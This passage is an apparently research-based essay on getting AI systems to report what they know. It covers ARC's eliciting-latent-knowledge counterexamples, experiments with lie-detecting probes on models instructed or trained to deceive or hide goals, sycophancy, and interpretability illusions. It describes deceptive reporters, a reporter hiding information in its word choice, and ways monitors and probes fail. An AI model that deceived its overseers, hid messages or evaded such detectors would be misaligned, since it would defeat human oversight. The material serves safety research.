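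Another objection is that companies want systems that run experiments, use tools and carry out tasks, so a system that only answers questions may lose out commercially. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can do the searching and use the tools while the Predictor stays unchanged. This is plausible for looking things up, but they don't extend their safety argument to a full agent built around the Predictor, and many customers would want such an agent.

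The 2025 plan allowed for some of these difficulties. In the short term, the group meant to adapt an existing leading model into a guardrail for other AI systems and accept weaker assurances. The long-term goal was to train a Predictor from scratch. By July 2026 the main public result was the formal argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, presents the argument as a foundation, says LawZero is now researching agentic extensions, and refers to experiments that could test the assumptions. Neither the announcement nor the paper reports results from a trained Predictor.

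Some of the proposed experiments wouldn't need the complete system. Researchers could fine-tune an ordinary language model on contextualised data with the new objective and see whether it reasons more accurately or behaves more safely. They could also read samples of the Explainer's output to see whether it explains claims by facts about the world, and ask the same question in several wordings to see whether the probability changes. If a Predictor gave a 90% probability that the meter was faulty but only 60% that it was "not measuring correctly", researchers could tell it had failed without knowing anything about its motives.

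## The case that both channels can end up telling people what they expect

A Predictor that gave the same wrong answer in every wording would pass that last test. It might give such answers if its training had taught it what reviewers conclude about meters rather than whether meters work. Christiano and colleagues argue that training on human labels can have this effect even when the system has no motive to deceive anyone. They call the task of getting a system to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Their report, published in December 2021 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains no experiments. They propose one training method after another and, for each, look for a conceivable case in which it would fail.

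### The vault and the reporter

The example is a diamond that a thief can steal by tampering with a camera. The diamond sits in a vault with so many sensors and moving parts that the owner can't operate them, so an AI system does. The system's core is the predictor, a network that takes in the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video rates highest. The owner doesn't have to understand the actions and only looks at how they turn out.

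Some sequences of actions keep thieves out, while others end with a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond. Both can lead to the same video, and so to the same rating, so the search does not favor the one that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, partly because people might have to go on adding sensors to keep up with their own security system. They would rather find out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond.

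The predictor outputs only video, so they propose giving it a second output, called a reporter. The reporter uses the predictor's activations to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it keeps answering correctly in cases they can't follow.

### Two reporters that fit every label

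Suppose the predictor records what occupies every point in the room, while the owner uses terms such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the points for the diamond and converts its position into the owner's terms. Another, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and answers with what a person would believe after seeing them. The table shows each reporter's answer to the question about the diamond.

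| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label people give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief puts up a crooked photo of the diamond | Diamond, with the photo's edge visible | No | No | No |
| A thief replaces the video feed with a flawless fake | Diamond | No | Yes | A mistaken yes, or none |

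Both reporters match the label whenever people can see what happened, and they disagree only about the flawless fake. If people label that case, they label it "yes", and training penalises the direct translator for its correct answer. If they leave it out, both reporters get a perfect score. More labels of the same kind can't help, because the reporters disagree only where people would reach a false conclusion and so give the wrong label.

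Even a few labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and get five wrong, a simulator that copies their mistakes matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches 9,995. Christiano and colleagues think careful labelling could deal with this, for example by penalising an answer only when people are certain that another is better. But even without mistakes, the two reporters would still match the labels equally well.

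People could get better labels by staging thefts themselves. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weak points and a tester secretly exploits number 9. An observer who checks only three others would miss the attack, but the tester can label the case correctly. A reporter that simulates the observer would then get some answers wrong. However, a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100 weak points. It would match the tester's labels and still miss an attack that depends on physics nobody understands.

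AI assistants might teach people the physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that this could take far more resources than training the predictor did, because training finds patterns that predict well whether or not anyone can understand them. A future network might predict how proteins fold using far fewer resources than any system would need to explain the folding to biologists. People could also try adopting the predictor's model of the world, but it might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond.

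### Why the human simulator may be simpler

Both reporters fit the labels, so the result depends on which one is easier to learn in training. Developers can influence this by penalizing complexity, for example through a penalty on large weights. This seems at first to favor the direct translator, which only has to look things up, while the human simulator needs a model of how people reason.

But the size of the human simulator depends only on people, while the direct translator has to turn the predictor's concepts into human ones, and there is no obvious limit to how different those can be. The ELK report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to fixed rules. In the report's version, the predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they have learned to recognise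 objects from how these counts change. One such object moves diagonally at a steady speed.

To answer questions about that object, the direct translator has to contain its exact pattern of cells. Five cells are easy to store, but if the object had a million, the translator would have to store them all, while the human rule might still be that the object moves diagonally at a steady speed. For large enough objects, the human simulator is therefore the simpler reporter. It may be simpler still in practice, since a predictor that deals with people already needs a model of how they think, and the reporter could reuse it.

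A penalty on computing time runs into a similar problem. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, answering almost any question may mean consulting a great many of them. The translator still has a lasting advantage because the predictor has already done the hard reasoning, while a human simulator has to work backwards from the video to its causes. Christiano and colleagues consider a time penalty more hopeful than a simple complexity penalty. They couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to make translation the faster method.

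They also considered penalising a reporter for using activations that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the finished video last, so a reporter that needs it would get the largest penalty. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera perfectly and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet settled whether the robber will take it. A reporter could reduce its penalty by stopping at that point and answering that the diamond is safe.

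### Checking the answers against each other

A human simulator would easily pass the consistency check that Burns and colleagues used in place of labels, because reviewers who believe the drug works also believe that "the drug doesn't work" is false.

Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler check. Suppose that in some attempted robberies the vault's machinery keeps accessing one spot in the camera's memory, which has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera so that it shows a safe diamond. The vault also has a 1% chance of stopping the robber. The predictor's calculations include all of this, so the diamond looks safe in about half of its videos. The owner doesn't know that the memory access matters and believes that tampering and a successful defence each have a 1% chance. When the diamond looks safe, the owner therefore thinks the two explanations are about equally likely.

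Across all the videos, a human simulator would report tampering in about 25% and a safe diamond in about 25%, but almost never both. If the two reports were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6% of videos. A direct translator would report tampering in 49%, a safe diamond in 1% and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the two were unrelated. Someone who compared enough answers could notice that the human simulator gives both reports together less often than chance would predict.

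A reporter that has to pass this check could learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappears. To do that, it would need to detect where the owner's beliefs are wrong, and a model twice the size of the owner's might be enough. Such a model would take little compute compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. The reporter could then pass the check without translating anything. The paper calls this argument "very far from watertight" and suggests there may be some check that gives translation the advantage.

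### What the prize entries tried

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose solutions in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to get past every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then described how each family of winning proposals could still fail.

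Some entrants noticed that a human simulator must answer identically for two identical videos, even if a thief took the diamond in only one case. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. A reporter can earn this reward without conveying anything beyond what the video shows. Suppose a person watching a certain type of video would be 95% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter could use the predictor's activations as a random seed, the starting number from which a program generates random choices, and answer "no" in 5% of cases. Its answers would then vary with the activations and look plausible to people, but it would be no more likely to answer "no" when the diamond was gone.

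Other entrants wanted to reward answers that help a second AI system, for example one that has to guess the predictor's activations. But the reporter could hide information for this system in its choice of words. Allowing only short, fixed answers could prevent that, but the reporter might then hide the information in its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

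The proposal closest in spirit to written theories would force part of the prediction through human concepts. Partway through its calculation, the predictor would describe the situation in the owner's terms, pass the description to a model of human reasoning, and use the result to finish the video. An accurate description might save the predictor some work, but a human simulator's would save none, since it could only repeat conclusions that follow from a video the predictor had already made.

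ARC's counterexample is that a false description might save the predictor more computation than a true one. If the predictor needed the result of a long calculation, it could describe a room with a computer in the corner running that calculation, and make everything that happens next depend on the computer's output. The model of human reasoning would then have to do the calculation to work out what happens next. The description would use only human concepts and would help the predictor, but it would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

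### A probe is a reporter, and so is a trained author

The probe for faulty meters is a very small reporter. Its labels came from engineers who opened the meters, so a probe that tracked the reviewers' opinions would have done badly. The labels can't rule out a probe that tracks what a careful engineer would find rather than whether the meter is faulty, but that hardly matters for blood-pressure meters, because engineers rarely miss a fault. It matters more when the labels come from people who have read the same records as everyone else, or when nobody can inspect the object directly.

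A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations is too simple to simulate a person by itself, but the language model it reads has learned to predict what people write. The model's activations may well include a pattern for "a reviewer would say the drug works", and a probe could pick out that pattern as easily as one for "the drug works". In some experiments, probes have recovered another person's opinion instead of the correct answer.

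Sparse autoencoders don't learn from human labels, but people still have to decide what each direction represents. Christiano and colleagues think this is fairly easy when a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is there, because researchers could distinguish it from a neuron for "people think there is a diamond" by looking at how it relates to other neurons. They expect trouble when a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the activations, because a search flexible enough to find that function could also "make up" the structure researchers hoped to see. They therefore think interpretability faces nearly the same problem as training a network to answer questions.

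The argument applies to a system that writes theories and learns from people's ratings of them, because such a system is a reporter that gives longer answers. In the blood-pressure trial, a human simulator would write up the drug theory in full, because the reviewers would have reached that theory themselves. The same could happen with other scientific theories.

The Scientist AI doesn't learn from ratings, so nobody would penalise it for contradicting reviewers. It would still have to use measurements and proofs that people have checked to learn what statements about the world mean. In those examples, "the meter is faulty" and "a careful person would conclude that the meter is faulty" are nearly always true together. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor will interpret such statements as people intend, which is close to assuming that training finds the direct translator.

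### How much a worst case proves

The ELK report doesn't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. It uses a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case that defeats it. The case only has to be possible, not likely. The report adopts this standard out of concern that a method could work on systems about as capable as people and then fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another.

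Many people who work on AI expect ordinary training to avoid this problem. The predictor has already computed what happened, so reading off the result may be the most natural way to answer, and Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight. A reporter that starts out translating for a small predictor might also keep doing so as the predictor grows, because each small adjustment is easier than switching to a different method. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, very different way of making predictions during training. The reporter would then need a new translation, and simulating a person might be easier than learning one.

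This counterexample, like most of the others, works only if the translation is more complicated than a model of human reasoning. That seems unlikely for the hospital's question, since "the meter reads a point lower each week" is simple in almost any terms. It seems more likely for conclusions drawn from patterns that no scientist has named, and people would especially want an AI system's help with those. The report shows that good labels don't guarantee a truthful reporter, but only experiments can show how often training goes wrong.

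*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also describes a strategy for dealing with a powerful system at short notice: train many reporters, with different penalties and different people providing the labels, and treat an action as dangerous if any one of them reports tampering. A reporter that contradicts what people would believe is probably not simulating them, so it deserves attention even when it is outnumbered. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing. According to the paper, such a mixture might work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly break down for models large enough to learn or plan internally.

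### Where ARC's work stands

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its approach, and its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the methods in the ELK report as alternatives that "we are no longer pursuing". ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of how a network's calculations produce its behaviour that are precise enough to predict it. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the vault example again to show how such explanations could help. A diamond that stays in place and a doctored video feed lead to the same predicted video through different mechanisms, so researchers might be able to tell them apart without asking a reporter.

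The evidence for this approach is still slight. In small language models, a method based on these ideas estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling, but no better than searching for inputs that trigger them.

Christiano has returned to ARC as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he writes that the plan depends on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that everything a network does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. The idea of using AI assistants to teach people whatever the predictor has learned failed because of this same gap between finding a behaviour and explaining it. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.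 If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

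## Do activations carry what the system leaves out of its text?

Christiano and colleagues reasoned from hypothetical cases. Testing their worry on a real network requires a model that gives wrong answers and independent evidence that it contains the right ones. Since 2023, researchers have trained models to answer wrongly, told them to lie or put them under pressure, then looked for the right answers in the activations.

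A probe that succeeds in such a test could be tracking the truth, the model's belief or an attempt to mislead. If the hospital's system writes, "The east-ward meter is sound," the probe could be tracking whether the meter is sound, whether the system believes it is, or whether the system is trying to mislead the reader.

| Situation | Is the sentence true? | Does the system believe it? | Is it trying to mislead? |
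|---|---|---|---|
| The records leave out the wards, so nothing in them reveals the drift | No | Yes | No |
| The system has computed the drift but writes what reviewers like to read | No | No | Yes |
| A trainer has asked the system to play a careless nurse | No | No | No |
| The meter works, but the system wrongly concludes that it drifts and hides this | Yes | No | Yes |

In many experiments, every lie is false, contradicts the model's belief, and follows an instruction to deceive, so a probe can succeed by tracking any one of these properties.

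Most of the studies evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A probe that tends to score honest answers higher than lies has an AUROC below 0.5.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" did. In the addition task, the model was trained to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high, as in 21 + 34 = 65. They made 96 such models from 12 sets of questions and eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

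The researchers fitted probes only on Alice's easier questions, because people could check those answers, and then applied them to Bob's harder ones. A probe fitted to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average against the correct answers, while one fitted to the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe closed 75% of that gap, for a score of about 0.79 (0.53 + 0.75 × 0.34). It closed 89% when the questions were no harder than those it was fitted on. Burns and colleagues' method for questions without labels closed only 15% when fitted on all the questions.

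A network can represent the right answer while its output is wrong. The middle layers showed this most clearly, and probes on later layers were less predictable. But the setup may have made the task easier, because the simplest way to accept 65 for Bob is to compute the correct answer, 55, first. Bob's name also works as a trigger, and nothing suggests that the models were trying to make Bob believe anything. These probes tracked the truth, or what the model would have told Alice.

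### A probe that found Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, explained why a method without labels might do badly. The penalty that Burns and colleagues minimise is zero whenever a probe gives one of the two texts, "Yes" or "No", a probability of 1 and the other 0. A probe can do that with any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a Tuesday, by giving the 1 to the "Yes" text when the question has the property and to the "No" text when it doesn't. A probe that detects mentions of Tuesday can therefore reach zero penalty just as a probe for truth can.

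In practice the method finds whatever stands out most in the activations. The researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, while many of the probes detected the added word perfectly.

They then replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion well but the review's actual sentiment badly. In another test, the prompt explained only that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting values, and almost half of them gave Alice's answer about companies and the correct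 answer about everything else.

This looks like the human simulator from the vault example, with Alice in the owner's place. The researchers are more cautious, noting that in the film test the probe may only have detected whether the words "positive" and "negative" in the prompt matched. Ordinary probes trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments. The researchers expect the problem to persist beyond this method, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent.

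### Lies on instruction

Researchers can train a probe to detect lies directly if they have labeled examples. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, including one about insider trading. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a cut-off that flags 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

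That rate is still useful, but the training method leaves unclear what the probe detects. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. He told the models to answer factual questions honestly or falsely, and his probes scored at least 0.998. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, however, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. The probes scored these cases just as highly as the real lies (0.999 against 0.998 in the 4-billion-parameter model). They apparently detected the instruction to lie, or an intention it produced, rather than a false statement.

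The probes also transferred poorly. In the largest model, a probe trained on the factual lies scored 0.46 on lies told in role-play. It scored 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's own estimated belief, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Changing the style of the text, such as to pirate talk or Shakespearean English, reduced the largest model's probes to chance. Training on four styles restored the score to 0.98 on four others, so the failure with styles came from narrow training data, not from anything missing in the network. Kumar, the study's only author, tested only instructed lies in one family of models.

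*Rift* (2026) reports that, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. But all the lies came from the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than lying.

### Agreeing with the user

The hospital is worried about a system that writes what its reviewers already think, which researchers call sycophancy. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested it separately in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then asked again, adding that the user had relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the comparison cases, the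 question and biography were the same, but the user favoured the answer the model had already given.

Probes trained on other kinds of truth worked well on each other's test data. For instance, a probe trained on true and false empirical facts also worked on logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. But these probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, barely better than guessing, and they failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

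But a probe trained on all the types together did about as well on each as a probe trained on that type alone, so the activations contained the information. Probes trained without examples of sycophancy used the wrong direction in the activations to detect it. This seems to be partly due to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy before that training and 0.62 after it.

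Changing the activations along the direction common to all the types made the model's answers slightly worse, while changing them along directions specific to one type improved the answers by a larger amount. The network may therefore represent the general direction but make little use of it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* likewise found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

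### Why real examples are scarce

Researchers need examples of sycophantic lies to build a probe for them, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as purposeful deception. Developers train assistants to be honest, so researchers usually have to provoke a lie, which makes it harder to tell what the model was doing.

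A deceptive answer may be only a reflex. The researchers give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out, because whining has led to playtime in the garden. One could test whether the dog is trying to fool anyone by seeing if it gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. In the hospital case, one could tell the system that the reviewers already know about the meter. If it still left the meter out, the omission would look more like a habit than an attempt to hide the meter from them.

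Role-play causes a different problem, because a model told to act as a dishonest press officer may be following instructions without trying to deceive the person it talks to. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a model that contradicts what it wrote earlier may be honest both times.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight families of models. They first labelled an answer a lie if it conflicted with the model's answer under neutral conditions. When they had GPT-5 review the cases with all the information available, about a quarter of the labels changed. Many answers labelled sycophantic had probably changed by chance, since adding a hint also sometimes moved the model away from the user's opinion.

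Cooney and colleagues point to a circularity in every test of this kind. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need a way to detect the belief, which amounts to a lie detector. Their test cases can therefore include only lies that some method already detects, which excludes any lie that leaves no trace outside the activations.

Ignoring intention avoids part of the difficulty. *Telling FIBS* looks only for statements that the model believes to be false, and accepts three kinds of evidence for the belief: something earlier in the conversation establishes the fact, the model gives a different answer without pressure, or its training required it to learn the fact. This makes labelling practical but excludes misleading statements that are true. In tests by Giannouris and colleagues, models working towards an objective distorted their summaries mostly through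 order and wording, so a detector built on this definition could fail to flag any of those summaries.

### Lies that came from training

An instruction to lie is visible in the prompt, but a hidden aim acquired in training is not. *Liars' Bench*, a dataset by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), includes both. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), models in one category deny knowing an answer when the user announces a harmful purpose, and models in another claim the opposite of an earlier description of themselves. Cooney and colleagues summarise the *Liars' Bench* findings as showing that existing detectors, including linear probes, have near-chance accuracy in many settings.

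They suspected that some of the trained models in such tests were not lying but had only learned to produce a certain sentence. So they trained 13 new versions of two Qwen models and looked for evidence of the hidden belief in other tasks. One version acts on a belief that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. When asked whether it thinks the user is male or female, it writes that it has no information.

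The score in the table is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Detector | What it reads | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
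| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning and the answer did better on the trained models, at 0.82. The comparison favours the language model, because the researchers had discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The first probe's drop in performance also comes partly from its cut-off. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but too few scored above the cut-off to be flagged.

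*Telling FIBS* reports much better results on seven of these models and one new model of its own. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on lies about which country a city is in, and read one layer at one point in the text. The newer probes were trained on about 153,000 varied transcripts, and the most powerful one reads six layers over many words. It scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. In one comparison, two models give the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them has. Nobody could tell them apart from the text, but the probe did so almost perfectly (0.995). The researchers had left out unclear cases, and scores were lower, at 0.81 and 0.83, for the two models with a secret about the user's gender.

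The oddest result came from a model trained to recommend a particular cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. With those customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while flagging 2% of honest answers. When the prompt marked the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and denied having the goal in the same way, but the probe caught only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal in that setting. Activations depend on the input, so a clean reading in one conversation is weak evidence of how the same network will behave in another.

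Model size matters less consistently. Cooney and colleagues studied 31 models that were told to lie, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and found that all four detectors did better on the more capable models. The probes in *Telling FIBS* were also weakest on the smallest models. Kumar's narrowly trained probes were more fragile on larger models, but adding varied styles to the probes' training removed that pattern.

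### Probing or asking

A probe is worth the extra work only if it finds something that a simpler method would miss. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared several methods on Claude models in five settings, without using labelled examples from those settings. In one setting, the model obeys instructions written in a simple cipher and denies knowing about them. Asking the model whether its own statement was truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking a version trained to be more honest gave 0.88. Truth probes did worse than these simple approaches.

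In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give clues to a secret word without using the word. They recovered it from both the model's outputs and its internals.

The comparison is closer in *Telling FIBS*. On the models with hidden goals, the probabilities the models gave to admitting or denying a lie did about as well as the best probe (a median of 0.913 against 0.908). These probabilities come from the output, but a reader who sees only the finished text doesn't get them. The probes had an advantage over language models that monitored an agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. In simulated tasks where the agent had a secret second assignment, the best probe scored 0.987 and the strongest monitor 0.977. With cut-offs set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the gap on the largest Qwen model was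 25 to 28 percentage points. The agents had an instruction to pursue the secret task, but a probe that detected only this instruction would also have flagged the steps they took before starting on the task, which counted as innocent.

Asking works partly because nobody had trained these models to keep up a lie under questioning. Wang and colleagues point out that their models had learned to lie but not to defend the lies consistently in other contexts. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to report their own lies, and the AUROC reached 0.95 on kinds of lie from the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. There may also be cases where neither method can work. In some of the Hopkins tests, a star beside a wrong answer led the model to choose it and then justify the choice without mentioning the star. Perhaps the part of the network that writes the justification never receives the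 information that the star mattered. If so, the model would not be hiding anything, just as Claude was not when it described carrying the 1.

### What the hospital could expect

A probe for the faulty meter has the best support, because engineers can supply the labels and the probe has to detect a fact about the world. Mallen and colleagues' probes detected such facts even where the model's answers were wrong, and they generalized fairly well to harder questions.

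How well a probe detects lies would depend on which lies it was trained on. In the experiments with instructed lies, probes trained on similar examples usually scored above 0.95. The report about the drug would be closer to sycophancy, so a probe trained on other falsehoods might score little better than chance. The hospital would need examples of its own system giving way to reviewers, with evidence in each case of what the system had concluded beforehand.

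Even the corrected probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would produce many false alarms if lies were rare. Among 1,000 reports of which five were lies, it would catch about four and wrongly flag about ten honest ones. Reviewers could still check those 14 or so reports by hand instead of all 1,000.

None of these experiments separates an intention to mislead from a false statement, an instruction or a trained habit. They also test only networks that nobody has trained to defeat the probe. In those networks, the activations often do carry what the text omits, most reliably for facts and for the kinds of lie the probe was trained on.

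## How a reading of activations can be made wrong

Training can change a network's activations so that a reader no longer detects what it used to. This happens when developers reward the network for passing the reader's test, and it doesn't require any intent to deceive. Readings also go wrong without such training, because the reader may misinterpret the activations or the network may have no concept that matches the one the reader is looking for.

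### A neuron with three meanings

People often label a neuron or a feature by reading the texts where it is most active. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a language model from Google, with 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer was most active on those about what a song meant. In Wikipedia passages, it was most active on sentences that began with a date and described an event, and in novels, on sentences where characters took things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had used only one collection would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

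Many other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and agreed there was a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. They also agreed there was a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions in the activations, which nobody had reason to think represented anything.

The researchers' explanation is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, and that each collection occupies its own region. The ten strongest sentences in any direction therefore tend to come from one small neighbourhood and resemble each other. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking and those in Chile are mostly in or near a desert, but "north" doesn't mean "German-speaking" or "desert". Bolukbasi and colleagues also found evidence that some directions keep their meaning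 everywhere, while others have a meaning only within one collection. A probe trained on one kind of lie may have found a direction that has its meaning only within one collection, which would fit the failures on role-play and sycophancy.

### What the strongest response leaves out

Researchers who study image classifiers can also generate an example instead of searching for one. In feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen unit of the network responds as strongly as possible. People then look at the image to see what the unit detects.

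Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked whether a standard classifier processes feature visualisations as it processes photographs. If a visualisation shows what the network responds to in a cat, it should activate much the same units as a photo of a cat. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for visualisations and for photos of the same class were about as dissimilar as the activations for photos of unrelated classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

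They also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from a unit's strongest and weakest responses. Suppose two units in the hospital's system always respond between 0 and 1. Both respond at 1 to a treated patient on the east ward and at 0 to a placebo patient on the west ward. For a placebo patient on the east ward, the first unit responds at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, so the first behaves like a detector for the drifting meter and the second like a detector for the drug. A visualisation of either unit could still show the same two patients. Someone who sees only those two can't do better than guess 0.5 for everyone else, since any other guess would be further off for one of the units.

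The proof extends this to neural networks in general. No way of interpreting the extremes guarantees a better prediction than guessing the midpoint, or even lets the reader reliably tell whether a new response will be closer to the top or the bottom. Guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight-line function of one number. This is a worst-case result, like the counterexamples in the ELK report, so a visualisation may still be informative about many real units. The researchers recommend using visualisations to get ideas about a unit but not to confirm them.

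### Many explanations for one small network

Replacing an activation and watching the output is a stricter test, but more than one explanation can still pass.

Suppose a tiny network raises an alarm when exactly one of two meters reads high. It could compute whether at least one meter is high and whether both are, then raise the alarm if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could compute whether only meter 1 is high and whether only meter 2 is, then raise the alarm if either is true.

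| Meter 1 high | Meter 2 high | Alarm | Either high | Both high | Only meter 1 high | Only meter 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The alarm is the same under both methods, but the steps leading to it differ. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on this task, known as XOR, that were small enough to check every part. In one network with two inner layers of three neurons, they found 85 different parts that could each do the whole task alone without error. Each part could be consistently interpreted as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average.

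They also worked in the opposite order, starting with two candidate methods and looking for places in the network that might carry out each one. They replaced internal values and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network were using that method. Both methods passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

As the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from the parts rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is very different from these toy networks. A language model also has far more possible inputs, so researchers have more chances to find one on which two explanations disagree.

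Some researchers think the worry is overstated. Makelov and colleagues argued that replacing an activation can switch on pathways the network normally leaves unused, so an explanation can appear to work without describing what the network usually does. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer that even intuitive, desirable explanations would count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions observed in practice to how the experiments trained and evaluated the method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined quantity. Even if it is, many explanations can fit equally well, as the 85 parts did.

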